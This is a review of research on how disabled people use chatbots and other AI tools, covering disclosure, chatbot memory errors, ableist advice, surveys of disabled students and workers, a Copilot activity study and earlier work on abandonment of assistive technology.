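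Now suppose she tells a chatbot instead, while asking about the same medicine. A chatbot without memory uses the information only in that conversation, but one with memory may use it in any later one, so the conditions have changed even though she typed the same words. She may be glad of a reminder if she later plans a holiday with a lot of swimming, but she probably won't want one when she asks for help with a birthday card.

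### Stating a need instead of a diagnosis

When Taheri asked participants whether they had told a chatbot about their disability, six of the 12 began by describing an instruction they had given it. P10, who is blind, tells the chatbot that they use a screen reader and don't want unnecessary asterisks. P4 asks for wheelchair-accessible outings but has never named their condition, spinal muscular atrophy, because "it didn't seem like a requirement". P4 takes the same approach with people. In five and a half years, their employer hasn't asked for the diagnosis and P4 hasn't offered it.

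What people disclose also depends on the task. P6, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, doesn't mention anxiety when asking ChatGPT to format a bibliography, but does when asking for comments on their writing, so that the comments will be constructive. P12, who has hearing loss, hasn't told chatbots about it, partly because a typed conversation is already accessible.

Five participants named a condition, either to ask a medical question or because they expected the name to convey a lot in a few words. P3, who has spinal muscular atrophy, assumed a chatbot would infer from the name whether they could stand.

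A chatbot can also infer things from a diagnosis that the user didn't mean. Wohn and colleagues, who tested how mentioning autism changes advice, also had the models advise users who stated a single trait, such as poor social skills, or its opposite. Stating the trait changed the advice significantly in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and mentioning autism did so in 36. But the two often had their largest effects in different situations, and the average correlation between their effects ranged from 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. So the word "autistic" seems to bring in assumptions that a list of the person's traits wouldn't.

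Several autistic people in that study said they would rather describe their relevant traits than say they are autistic. One recommended asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. Stating a trait changes the advice even more often than disclosing autism does, but at least the user chooses what the chatbot takes into account.

Even then, users don't have full control. P8, who is blind, doesn't remember telling ChatGPT this, and thinks it "picked up on it" from transcripts about blindness that P8 had uploaded.

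### Picturing the chatbot or the company

Six participants found it easier to tell a chatbot about their disability than to tell people. P2, who has muscular dystrophy, tells it everything "completely unfiltered" because it has no feelings about the information. P8, who is blind, would rather tell a chatbot than an Uber or Lyft driver, because drivers have cancelled after learning of P8's blindness.

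Three others told chatbots less than they would tell a person they trusted. P10 doubts the companies look after people's data. P12 has been through several data breaches and suspects that leaving out a name makes little difference because the company can tell who is asking anyway.

Taheri and colleagues argue that these two groups have similar privacy norms but apply them to different recipients. People who picture a discreet helper tell it what it needs to know, while those who picture a company storing the conversation are as careful as they would be with any large organisation. The first group knew that a company was involved, but this didn't affect what they told the chatbot. This argument fits survey answers in which people accept AI help with private documents unless a technology company would receive the images.

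The evidence for this is limited, though. The researchers sorted participants into the groups themselves, and two of the three cautious people were also among the lightest users. Someone who rarely uses a chatbot benefits less from sharing information and has less reason to take the risk, whoever they imagine will receive the information. P10 also said they were able to be careful because they had a sighted spouse and a paid service that describes images.

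P6 belongs to neither group because they fear being judged by the chatbot itself. They use ChatGPT without an account so that it can't build a profile of them and then "give me an evaluation of who I am".

People make a similar distinction when disability isn't the subject. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) studied people who use AI companions and found that many shared more as they grew closer to a companion that remembered them. One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, which they thought of as a "very intelligent box". But the choice may matter more for disabled people. P1, who had written their disability into a chatbot's settings, was quickly turned down for an internship at the company that makes it, and wondered whether somebody there had read about "all the things I struggle with". Nothing suggests that anyone had, but P1 has no way to find out.

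Five participants, including some from each group, could accept a company reusing their information to benefit others if it wasn't tied to their identity. P10 thought conversations with disabled people might correct some of the stereotypes in the training data.

### Not having to explain again

Seven of the 12 participants welcomed a chatbot remembering their disability or facts about their body. P4 found it interesting when ChatGPT first offered accessible ideas because P4 had once mentioned a wheelchair. P5, who is blind, complained that their smart speaker "just cannot remember I'm blind." They were about to pay for ChatGPT, partly so they wouldn't have to keep reminding it.

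*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that general users also like not having to repeat themselves, but repetition takes some disabled people far longer. A 12-word reminder takes seconds to type at ordinary speed and six minutes at two words a minute, and without memory the user has to type it in every new conversation. Taheri and colleagues therefore warn that weakening memory to protect privacy will make chatbots harder for slow typists to use. Participants P6 and P10 choose to repeat themselves so that the company stores less.

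### Stored facts in the wrong place

One participant, P2, told a chatbot that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever the chatbot suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. P2 has stopped correcting it and scrolls past the line. Another participant, P1, had a similar problem while planning a trip, when every answer recommended the same wheelchair-taxi company.

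P11 does research for clients, and a chatbot began treating a client's details as P11's own. It listed P11 as working for organisations they had never worked for. P2 has separate personas in Google's Gemini for nutrition and mental health. When P2 asked Gemini, outside either persona, where to have dinner with a friend, it replied that the suggestion didn't fit their diet. P2 complained that they were "not asking the diet one".

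Errors like these may come from how chatbots retrieve stored facts. Many memory systems search for facts about the user that seem related to a new request, then give them to the model with the request. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, found that the systems it examined retrieved facts even when they were completely irrelevant, and that the models then gave them too much attention. P2's chatbot may also have retrieved a fact about drinks and caregivers this way and treated it as an instruction. *PersistBench* (2026) counts it as a safety failure when a stored fact from one part of a user's life carries over into another, and calls this "cross-domain leakage".

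Participants could report only the mistakes they noticed. The stored facts are a better guide to what a chatbot holds about a user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these facts, taken from the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users in the United States and Europe. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without being asked. The researchers counted a request only if the message contained a word such as "remember" or "save", so they may have missed a few.

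OpenAI says that ChatGPT shouldn't store health information unless the user asks, yet 35% of the 80 users in the study had some in memory. Only about 4% of entries concerned health, but users with any memories averaged more than 30 entries each, and one health entry was enough to count a user in the 35%. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the entries and agreed with human labellers only 74% of the time. The study didn't select people for disability, and people who have to mention an impairment to get a usable answer probably have more health entries than average.

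P4 suggested that a chatbot should bring up an old fact only if it is relevant to the new question, and should say where the fact came from and why it matters now. P4 wouldn't want the chatbot to keep some things at all, such as questions about "feminine health".

### Ignoring what the user cannot do

Chatbots also failed to use what people had told them when it was relevant. Five participants had told a chatbot about a physical limit and then got advice that ignored it. P2 had told a chatbot about their muscular dystrophy, but when they mentioned feeling unwell, it told them to get up and take a walk. P7, who has a spinal cord injury and can curl their biceps, got exercises that needed their wrists. P3, who can't stand, had already named their condition when they asked about a medicine, but the chatbot warned them not to stand up too quickly.

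P3 thought OpenAI included the warning to avoid being sued. It may instead be the standard warning for medicines that can lower blood pressure. In that case, the risk might still apply when someone lifts P3 from a bed into a wheelchair, so a chatbot that used its information about P3 would have reworded the warning instead of leaving it out.

Turning memory off would have prevented the remark about the bottle cap, but the chatbot would then ignore users' limits more often. Developers therefore have to watch for both mistakes, and they increasingly use other AI models to score how well a chatbot adapts to its user. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests these AI judges on 403 scenarios in which a chatbot either uses a person's history properly or makes a known mistake. None of the scenarios was designed around disability.

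In a sample judged by both people and AI, people recognised 94.4% of the answers that neglected something relevant, compared with 63.9% for the best reported AI judge. Marking the relevant parts of the conversation for the AI judges hardly helped. A company that relied on the AI judges' scores could easily stop its chatbot from mentioning irrelevant details, such as bottle caps, without noticing that it still tells wheelchair users to go for walks.

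Taheri and colleagues propose that a chatbot check each recommendation against the user's stated limits before giving it, which they say would take few resources. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this check would miss some conflicts, though perhaps fewer than the AI judges' scores imply. The judges often correctly marked an answer as wrong but labeled the error as using too much of the user's history when the answer had used too little. That confusion may not matter for a check that only has to stop bad answers.

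Most participants were more annoyed than hurt by these lapses. P2 said the lapses mainly wasted time. P5 objected to the apologies that followed: "I don't want your apology, I want your advice."

### Ableist advice

P6 asked ChatGPT what jobs would suit their access needs, which include feedback without harsh criticism. ChatGPT interpreted the request correctly but replied, in effect, that P6 should toughen up, since feedback is how people learn and grow. Separately, a writing assistant suggested changing P6's description of themselves from an author "with" multiple sclerosis to an author "despite having" it. P6, who is proud to be disabled, felt that the new wording presented the disease as an obstacle to their achievements.

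A better memory wouldn't have helped with either answer. P6 had asked for work that fitted a need, and in the remark about feedback ChatGPT treated that need as a fault to correct, though some people would call the remark ordinary career advice. P6 had heard the same thing from many people and assumed that ChatGPT got it from its training data.

Researchers were collecting disabled people's opinions of such answers before most people used chatbots. For *I wouldn't say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people asked an early conversational model for stories about disability. In one story, a man in a wheelchair can't cross a street without a ramp, so a little girl carries him. In another, a man with no legs becomes a successful comedian and buys two new legs.

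Participants rarely called these stories offensive. They used words such as "simplistic", and said the stories showed disabled people as passive, as wanting to be cured, or as inspiration for others. They suggested 33 other terms for rating the model's answers because words like "toxic" didn't describe what was wrong. Current models write far better stories, so these examples are mainly of historical interest. The problem with the ratings has lasted longer, since a filter that looks for insults would not flag a phrase like "despite having".

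Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, tested whether models recognise ableism. They collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist, and asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four models to rate how ableist each one was from 1 to 10.

| Average ableism rating | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
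| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |

Claude's ratings look too harsh and Gemini's too mild, partly because they used the scale differently. Claude rated both kinds of comment about a point higher than disabled people did, so it separated them almost as well. The disagreements are clearer in individual comments. One comment said that a certain word is a slur and harms people with dwarfism. Disabled people gave it 1.33 because it objects to ableism, while Claude gave it 6.6, perhaps because it contained the slur. A website that used such ratings to remove comments might silence the people it meant to protect.

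Another 40 disabled people read the explanations the models gave for their ratings. They agreed with some of the points but found the writing generic, clinical and judgmental. One described it as "condemnation with no explanation". The explanations averaged only 12 to 33 words, which may partly account for this reaction, and the readers had no human explanations to compare them with.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared GPT-4o's notes on a short story with a set combining notes by disabled people. Both sets marked ableist phrases, explained them and suggested alternatives. Just over 100 disabled people read both, believing that an AI had written them. They agreed with the two sets about equally, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's overall, 23.4% preferred the human set, and the rest had no preference. Participants liked the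 consistency and clear layout of GPT-4o's notes.

The human notes were at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues told the writers to sound objective, "like a spell checker would", and to leave out personal stories. Yet Phutane and colleagues' readers had found the AI's explanations lacking in personal experience and warmth. Smith's team then merged several people's notes, starting from drafts by GPT-4o. So the result shows that GPT-4o's notes can beat edited notes from a group, but they may not beat an explanation that one disabled person gives in their own way.

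GPT-4o had also written the stories. The researchers used a prompt based on one from Gadiraju and colleagues and kept generating stories until most of a small test group found ableism in them. So the model could identify ableism when asked to and still produce it when asked for a story. In 2023, GPT-4 likewise stated the rules for accessible charts and then broke them. A high score for spotting ableism is therefore weak evidence about the advice P6 would get.

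Disabled people don't always agree on what is ableist. In one story, Emily, who is blind, felt "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee filled the room. A third of participants called this ableist because it praises her for an everyday task. Developers can't settle such cases by asking one disabled person, and a model that avoided every phrase somebody disliked would be hard to use.

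All three studies tested models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may give P6 a better answer. In a more direct test, disabled people would bring their own problems to a current model and judge its advice, as autistic workers did with GPT-4.

### How participants kept information separate

Several participants manually separated contexts that a chatbot's memory would otherwise combine. P2 uses one company's chatbot for business and another's for personal life, and keeps separate versions for different clients. P2 would rather explain something again than let the chatbot mix things up, because "untangling the overlap is harder than instructing them on something new".

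P11 lets the chatbots store personal information but regularly asks each one what it has stored. The answers are about 90% right, and P11 corrects the rest. P3 reads the stored information with the developer tools in a web browser, which few people would know how to do. P5 protects their privacy from people nearby by turning off the phone's screen and speech and reading on a braille display.

Nine participants checked or corrected what chatbots told them. For example, P8 texts a sighted daughter to ask whether something looks all right, and P4 looks up places that a chatbot has called accessible and sometimes finds that they aren't.

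All this takes time and often skill. P2 has 15 years' experience in software but still decided that teaching the chatbot when to mention caregivers was "more effort than it's worth". Less experienced users might not know that the chatbot has a memory. P12 didn't know until the interview.

### The controls participants wanted

Taheri asked participants about three ideas of her own: a switch on each message for choosing whether the chatbot remembers it, separate personas with separate memories, and memories that expire. Eight people discussed the switch, and four of them didn't want it.

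P2 explained that the switch makes users decide too early. When P2 mentions their caregivers, they can't list every future conversation in which that will matter. The woman with epilepsy would have the same difficulty, since she can't know she will later plan a swimming holiday when she asks about her medicine. Taheri and colleagues treat this as the reason such switches fail, but the other three people had different objections. P7 doesn't notice when ChatGPT saves something, so wouldn't think to use the switch. P8 was happy with memory as it was. P9 didn't want a chatbot to remember them at all, so a switch that defaulted to "don't remember" might suit P9 quite well.

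The other four were more open to the idea or wanted to change it. P12 thought such options would be helpful. P3 wanted one button for a whole conversation, and P11 preferred to choose how long the chatbot kept something, for instance until a project ended. P1 thought better training might be the answer.

All five participants who discussed seeing what a chatbot has stored, or which stored facts it is using, liked the idea. P10 said they might share more if they could see what the company would keep. ChatGPT seems to have made this harder. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), by September 2026 it showed a "Memory Summary" by default instead of the earlier list of individual memories. A summary is easier to read, but it could leave out a mistaken fact that P11 would want to correct.

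Taheri and colleagues say openly which of their proposals have little support. Several participants' accounts support acting reliably on stated needs, keeping stored facts to the setting they came from, and putting memory controls inside the conversation. Only one or two people are behind each of the others:

- P4 alone asked for a notice when a stored fact has shaped an answer.
- P5, who uses a sibling's paid account, wanted control over who could get into it and was otherwise happy for ChatGPT to remember everything.
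- P11 suggested that companies delete data after a year.
- P3 wanted experts on their own condition to be able to switch off safety warnings.

P3 receives disability benefits and already knows to be careful not to affect their payments, but chatbots keep warning them about it. A general switch for turning off warnings could also hide one about a new medicine, so the researchers would limit it to a condition the user names and make it easy to reverse. Even that might be too broad for P3, because it could also hide the warning about standing, which needs rewording to suit their condition.

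The researchers also recommend that chatbots never ask about disability, because no participant wanted to be profiled. Their evidence is weak. Nobody suggested such questions and P10 disliked the idea, but P4 said they would have answered if asked. Some of Gadiraju and colleagues' participants wanted the chatbot to ask questions, which they thought would be less work than rewording their own. Asking whether someone needs step-free routes would probably bother fewer people than asking what is wrong with them.

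P6 set a condition that no memory setting could meet. More control would help, they said, "if AI were not so ableist".

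## Surveys of disabled students, workers and other adults

Twelve people's accounts can show how a chatbot's memory goes wrong, but not how common the problem is among disabled people or whether non-disabled people have it just as often. Larger samples can partly answer both questions if we know who is in them.

### Nine kinds of use

Mullen, Xue and Kudumu (2024), in *I'm treating it kind of like a diary*, interviewed 30 disabled people from the Boston area and analysed 18 of the interviews. They sorted the uses of chatbots into nine categories: ideas, writing, general knowledge, academic work, planning, leisure, social support, technical tasks and accessibility. Eleven of the 18 people used chatbots for writing and 11 for coming up with ideas, the two most common uses.

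Only one of the nine categories is specifically about accessibility. The others cover things anyone might do with a chatbot, such as planning a trip or inventing a game. One participant, who used ChatGPT as "a diary", typed unfiltered thoughts in a "sassy" tone and had it rewrite them diplomatically. Many non-disabled employees do something similar, but most of them could write the polite version themselves. A survey that only counts tasks would not show that difference.

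### Who answered the largest survey

Silverman and colleagues surveyed 1,735 American adults for the American Foundation for the Blind between July and October 2025. Of these, 1,070 reported a disability or health condition and 665 reported none. A working group of 19 disability organisations helped design the questions, which were in plain language. People could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language.

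Everyone in the sample used AI at least occasionally, so the survey can't show whether disabled people are more or less likely than others to use it. It also defined AI as "technology that can think, learn, and make decisions on its own", which includes Siri, automatic captions and self-driving cars. Voice assistants were the most common kind of AI, used by 88% of respondents, and many of the figures are of little use for understanding chatbot use.

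The respondents were unusually well educated and unusually likely to have a job. About 72% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 1,462 of the 1,735 were employed. At least 74% of the disabled respondents must have had jobs, even if all 665 non-disabled respondents did. That is far above the rate for disabled Americans in general. Only nine people reported an intellectual disability.

The survey report's figure of 21% for blind and low-vision people is their share of the whole sample, including people with no disability. They made up 34% of the disabled respondents, which strongly affects some of the comparisons.

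### Similar work, different access needs

Silverman and colleagues found that 68% of employed respondents (about 990 people) used AI at work. The most common uses these workers reported were writing (71%), research (63%) and note-taking (44%), with similar rates among disabled and non-disabled workers. This supports the impression from Mullen's interviews that most uses are ordinary.

The differences between disabled and non-disabled respondents were in their use of tools that turn pictures or sound into text. At work, 32% of disabled respondents used AI to describe images, compared with 13% of non-disabled respondents, and 25% used AI captions, compared with 14%.

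The first of these gaps depends on how many blind and low-vision people took part. If they made up 34% of the disabled workers, and sighted disabled workers used image descriptions only as often as non-disabled workers (13%), about 68% of the blind and low-vision workers would have to use them to bring the average for disabled workers up to 32%. At the same rates, a sample of disabled workers in which only 5% were blind or had low vision would average about 16%, close to the figure for non-disabled workers. Disabled workers in this sample did use image descriptions more than twice as often as non-disabled workers, but the difference may mostly reflect use by blind and low-vision workers.

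For some purposes, other differences matter more than disability. Among those who used AI for notes and writing, 48% of non-native English speakers did so at least weekly, compared with 29% of native speakers, whether or not they were disabled. Isaiah, the diarist who was anxious about emailing a professor in his second language, was both disabled and a non-native speaker, so his diary alone couldn't show which mattered more.

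Of those who used AI at work, 56% said it made their job easier and 44% said it made it harder, again with no major difference between disabled and non-disabled people. The 44% is surprisingly high, because 86% of those who used AI for notes and writing said it saved them at least a little time. One possible explanation is that people couldn't answer that AI made no difference, which seems likely because the two answers add up to 100%. When the researchers asked people who had used AI in a course whether it made learning easier, 61% said yes, 27% were unsure and only 12% said no. People may also save time on an email and still find their job harder, for instance if their employer then expects more emails.

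### Errors and harm

Among people who used AI image descriptions, 56% of disabled users called them "mostly accurate", compared with 46% of non-disabled users. For captions, the figures were 51% and 59%. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people are better able to detect mistakes in captions than in image descriptions. A deaf person can see when a caption makes no sense, and the suggestion also fits the interviews with blind people, who often had no reason to doubt a wrong description.

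The survey also asked people whether a mistake had ever hurt them or made their lives harder. The report gives only the number who described such a mistake, but dividing it by the approximate number of users gives a rough rate.

| Tool | Disabled users who described harm | Non-disabled users who described harm |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants | about 13% | about 13% |
| Image descriptions | about 19% | about 9% |
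| Captions | about 16% | about 6% |

Disabled people rated image descriptions as more accurate than non-disabled people did, but were about twice as likely to have been harmed by them. Both can be true if disabled people depend on the descriptions more. The figures are self-reported, so they leave out mistakes that users never discovered, and blind people probably miss more mistakes.

One person asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of ointment, and it answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". They noticed the mistake because ointment isn't chewed, but they might well have believed a more plausible one.

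Disabled job seekers also reported trouble with automated job tests. Of those who had taken one, 21 (15%) reported difficulties other than running out of time or having to change their computer's settings, compared with 3 (5%) of the non-disabled job seekers who had. One blind applicant had to make decisions based on pictures, so they asked ChatGPT what the pictures showed, but its answers kept changing. They didn't get the job, and thought this might have been one reason.

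### Therapy and private documents

Small studies contain many accounts of people using AI for emotional support. One of Mullen's participants said ChatGPT was "the only entity" that could understand him, and some of Giri and colleagues' interviewees used chatbots in place of human contact. But in the larger survey, only 8.8% of disabled and 7.2% of non-disabled respondents had used AI for therapy in the past two years.

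The word "therapy" may explain much of the gap. Alex, the diarist who took a harsh review to GPT to avoid burdening his friends, might well have answered no. The survey suggests few people treat a chatbot as a therapist, but it doesn't show how many use one to calm down after a bad day. Among those who had tried both AI and human therapy, 43% found AI less helpful and 29% found it more helpful. One disabled person told a chatbot about their chronic health problems, and it asked whether they had heard of the "death positivity movement". They called this "insult to injury", because they couldn't afford a human therapist.

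Disabled and non-disabled people again look similar in their concern for privacy. Silverman and colleagues found that blind people's willingness to have AI read a sensitive document fell from 60% to 16% if a technology company would receive the images. Among sighted people who used image descriptions, it fell from 55% to 21%, which suggests that blind people's long experience of depending on strangers may not explain their reluctance. Both groups apparently cared a lot about who would receive the information, as Taheri's interviewees did when they decided what to tell a chatbot.

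Sighted respondents' answers are harder to interpret, because most sighted people can read their own letters and would rarely have to decide whether to share images of them. A blind person who refuses to share the images may have to wait for a human reader. Some respondents also said that their employers banned AI tools because of privacy concerns, and that the tools would have helped them considerably at work.

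### Disabled students at Sheffield

Zhao, Cox and Xuanning (2025), in *The Use of Generative AI by Students with Disabilities in Higher Education*, surveyed students at the University of Sheffield in February and March 2024. The university had 7,188 registered disabled students, and 124 disabled students gave valid answers. That is about 1.7%, although the paper gives 1.4%.

The most common conditions were ADHD (43 students); dyslexia, dyspraxia and similar learning difficulties (36); autism (27); and mental health conditions (18). Some students had more than one. When asked how disability affected their writing, students most often mentioned proofreading, reading and making their meaning clear, and they used the word "struggle" 38 times.

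Ninety-six students (77%) used generative AI, and the other 28 rarely used it or refused to. ChatGPT was the most popular tool, with 65 users. Only 10 students used Gemini, the chatbot the university had approved. About nine in ten students paid nothing for AI, and many worried that those who could pay would have an advantage.

The main uses students reported depended on how the researchers asked. When students rated a list of ten writing tasks, the highest-rated were summarising reading, overcoming a mental block, brainstorming, rewriting phrases and structuring ideas. When they explained in their own words why they used ChatGPT, they most often mentioned refining their writing (24 students), followed by structuring it (22), explaining topics (18) and summarising (17). Overcoming a mental block, rated second in the list, had no separate category among these answers. People tend to forget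 to mention some uses unless a list reminds them, so the 17 students who mentioned summarising are probably a small part of the number who did it.

Survey respondents describe uses similar to those in the diaries and interviews. One student found searching for research papers "a tiring task, especially with ADHD", and another used ChatGPT for long readings when depression and anxiety made them lose focus.

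The students' concerns match those in the smaller studies less well. Students worried most about wrong answers and cheating. They worried much less about AI's environmental effects, which led some people in the smaller studies to stop using it, or about text that didn't sound like them, which troubled several of the diarists. The Sheffield students may have worried less about voice because about 95% of them were native English speakers, and because a chatbot's formal tone suits an essay better than a message to a friend.

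With so few responses, we can infer little from the 77% about disabled students as a whole. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people who use AI, or strongly oppose it, may have been more likely to reply. If users were three times as likely to reply as non-users, the true share would be about 53%. But if students who used AI were afraid to admit it and only half as likely to reply, the true share would be about 87%. A national survey from the same month, which the researchers cite, found that about two-thirds of all UK students had used AI. Differences in who chose to answer could easily explain the gap between that figure and 77%.

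### Saving effort or learning less

Pierrès, Darvishy and Christen interviewed 33 disabled students in Switzerland, France and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Exploring the role of generative AI in higher education* (2024). Twenty were neurodivergent and nine had a visual impairment. Twenty-three used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 30 thought it was useful for studying.

One student with a hearing impairment used to spend a whole day on a single online lecture. With AI, she could get through at least two a day and sometimes had free time left. Before starting a new topic, she asked ChatGPT for the main ideas, because she couldn't easily tell through her hearing aids what the lecturer was emphasising.

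Even so, 28 of the 33 students worried about relying on AI too much and how it might affect their studies. Twenty of them feared that they or other people would stop learning, thinking critically or checking information. Some of the diarists also feared losing skills. The Sheffield survey can't show how common this worry is, because none of the 11 concerns it listed was about learning less.

Pierrès and colleagues contrast their results with a survey of students in Pakistan that linked ChatGPT use to procrastination, memory loss and lower grades. They suggest the effect depends on why people use it. Students looking for a shortcut may learn less, whereas disabled students use it to get past barriers that shouldn't be there.

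This is persuasive for the student with the hearing aids, who was trying to get information her classmates could hear. It is less persuasive for a student who asks for a summary because the reading is too long to concentrate on. That is a good reason, but the student still hasn't read the text and may miss what reading it would have taught them. But a student who would otherwise have given up on the text has probably gained something from the summary. None of these studies tested what students learned, so they can't show how often each happens.

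The title of *I'd Never Actually Realized How Big An Impact It Had Until Now* (2025), a study of disabled university students by Atcheson, Khan and colleagues, suggests that some people don't think about how a tool affects them until a researcher asks. An answer worked out during an interview may be right, but it is more a first guess than a report of something the person had been observing.

The students whom Pierrès and colleagues interviewed were also likely to favour ChatGPT, because they had to have used it at least once and be interested in the subject. Many were recruited through university disability offices, so the sample included few students who had never asked for support.

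### Academic integrity and the fear of accusation

Twenty of the 33 interviewed students raised cheating or plagiarism as a concern. Some worried that their degree would be worth less if classmates cheated. Others weren't sure what they were allowed to do themselves.

More than half of the students said their university hadn't told them whether they could use ChatGPT. One student saw how it could help her but avoided using it much because she was afraid of failing her courses. A dyslexic student was cautious because they feared they might plagiarise a study without noticing. These interviews took place when many universities were still writing their rules, so students may have been given guidance since then.

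A Sheffield student's account shows why the rules are hard to write. The student asks ChatGPT to make a sentence or paragraph more concise, checks what it removed, and then revises their own text. A lecturer could regard this as proofreading, which universities often allow, or as letting ChatGPT do the writing.

Whether AI help undermines an assignment depends largely on what the assignment is meant to test. Correcting a dyslexic student's spelling doesn't interfere with a history essay that tests whether the student can build an argument from evidence, but it would defeat the purpose of a language exam that tests spelling. Summaries are a less clear case, because courses often teach students to understand difficult texts. One dyslexic student in the interviews wondered how well dyslexic people should need to spell when AI can correct them.

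Zhao and colleagues argue that the Sheffield students worried about unfair means partly because they preferred ChatGPT to the approved chatbot, and that this worry put some of them off using AI. Their survey doesn't establish this. It asked how concerned students were that AI "can be used in ways that breach academic integrity", and a student who resents classmates cheating could give the same answer as one who fears being accused. The 28 students who rarely or never used AI mentioned both unfair means and inaccuracy, but these were also the main concerns of the students who used it.

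The fear isn't unreasonable, because readers already mistake some autistic people's writing for a chatbot's, and at a university that mistake could lead to a misconduct case. Twenty-seven Sheffield students wanted training on how to use AI without breaking the rules, while only six asked for training specific to disability. *Using Generative AI to Make Learning More Accessible*, a report from Ontario's higher education quality council (HEQCO), also calls for more clarity about when students may use AI for access. The council surveyed over 500 students and interviewed 11 support staff.

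One solution is to permit AI as an individual adjustment, like extra time in an exam. Sidorkin (2025), in *AI as an Academic Accommodation for Students with Disabilities*, describes a cautious but growing trend towards this, with official policies and informal programmes covering writing, reading, note-taking and organisation. A student with written permission can show it to a lecturer who objects.

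But this would require students to disclose a disability and often to prove it, even though part of a chatbot's appeal is that students don't have to ask for it. Only three of the students whom Pierrès and colleagues interviewed could imagine ChatGPT as an accommodation in its own right, and two thought it would be unfair if only disabled students could use it. The researchers want universities to make the tools available to everyone and rethink what they assess. That would avoid forced disclosure, but it wouldn't help students whose lecturers ban AI in the meantime.

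Seven students feared that universities would treat chatbots as a reason to provide less help. One imagined people saying, "Yes, you have these tools, now do it." Nineteen of the 33 students already felt that their university gave them too little support. Some of their ChatGPT use made up for missing help, such as a note-taker, so a university that only counted ChatGPT users could mistake a gap in its services for a success.

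### Whether Copilot brought equal gains

Most of the evidence so far is people's own accounts of their use. Sesari and colleagues instead studied disabled programmers' public GitHub activity before and after Copilot became free in December 2024. They measured commits (saved sets of changes) and lines of code added or removed. They also looked at how often projects accepted developers' proposed changes, but too few developers had proposed changes in both periods for a proper test.

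To find disabled developers, researchers searched profiles for words such as "deaf", "ADHD" and "disabled". They found 9,753 profiles and narrowed these to 199 developers by removing false matches and people with little activity. The search terms included "ADD", for attention deficit disorder, but in all 51 "ADD" profiles they checked, the word meant something else. It usually came from the leftover prompt "Add a bio".

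The comparison group was 70 developers from the same search whose profiles turned out not to disclose a disability. They seem to be the people rejected in the final check, which would include anyone who had written something like "potentially ADHD", so some of them may be disabled. The researchers also didn't match them to the disabled developers in experience or type of work.

In six of the seven disability groups large enough to test, the typical developer made fewer commits after Copilot became free, and in five the typical developer changed more lines of code. All of these shifts could be chance except one, a median increase of 3,097 lines among the 45 people who described themselves simply as "disabled". Sesari and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have let these developers do more in each commit, or that they may just have committed their work less often. More lines don't necessarily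 mean more useful work, since a coding assistant can write longer code than needed.

The researchers also report that fewer developers in most groups were moderately active afterwards, as some became less active and others more active. The combined totals for the seven groups, which contain 191 people, are simpler to interpret.

| Commits in the period | Developers before | Developers after |
|---|---|---|
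| Fewer than 25 | 41 | 56 |
| 25 to 100 | 74 | 57 |
| More than 100 | 76 | 78 |

Nearly all of the overall shift was towards less activity, and most of it came from developers with ADHD. Among blind developers, the change amounted to one person. People may program less for many reasons, such as a new job where their code isn't public, so these numbers are not a sign that Copilot did harm.

The changes didn't differ significantly between the disability groups and the comparison group, so the study gives no evidence that equal access brought unequal gains, which is the question in the paper's title. It doesn't show that the gains were equal either. Some groups were very small, with only 13 deaf developers, and it is unclear whether there were any gains at all. Some developers had probably been using AI long before December 2024. When developers with disabilities named an AI tool in their commit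 notes, they most often named ChatGPT or Claude.

Activity records are still a useful check on what people say. Sesari and colleagues describe a study of a Norwegian public-sector IT organisation in which developers felt more productive with Copilot, although their recorded activity didn't rise significantly. The 86% of survey respondents who said AI saved them time on writing could be similarly mistaken. However, work can become easier without the number of commits increasing.

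The sampling method may also have hidden the largest effects. To be included, most developers needed at least 7 commits before Copilot became free and at least 5 afterwards. Anyone who took up programming because Copilot made it manageable, or gave it up because the new tools didn't work with their screen reader, would have been left out.

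## How these accounts compare with studies of earlier assistive technology

The GitHub study left out programmers who had given up on a tool because it didn't suit them, and most studies of chatbots miss such people too. For decades, researchers who study wheelchairs, hearing aids and other assistive devices have looked for people who obtained a device and then gave it up, which they call abandonment. They have also asked how a device looks to strangers, who chose its purpose and whether it replaces human help. These questions all apply to chatbots.

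### Why people stop using a device

Phillips and Zhao (1993), in *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment*, surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen, obtained and used their devices. Respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of them. They gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and were most likely to stop during the first year or after five years. The researchers linked four things to abandonment:

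- Nobody had considered the user's opinion when choosing the device.
- The device was easy to obtain.
- The device performed poorly.
- The user's needs or priorities changed.

*Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Petrie, Carmien and Lewis, 2018) reports that changing needs had the strongest link with abandonment. Abandonment was also linked to easy access, which is harder to explain. Perhaps people who get a device easily haven't thought carefully about whether it suits them, or lose little when they stop using it.

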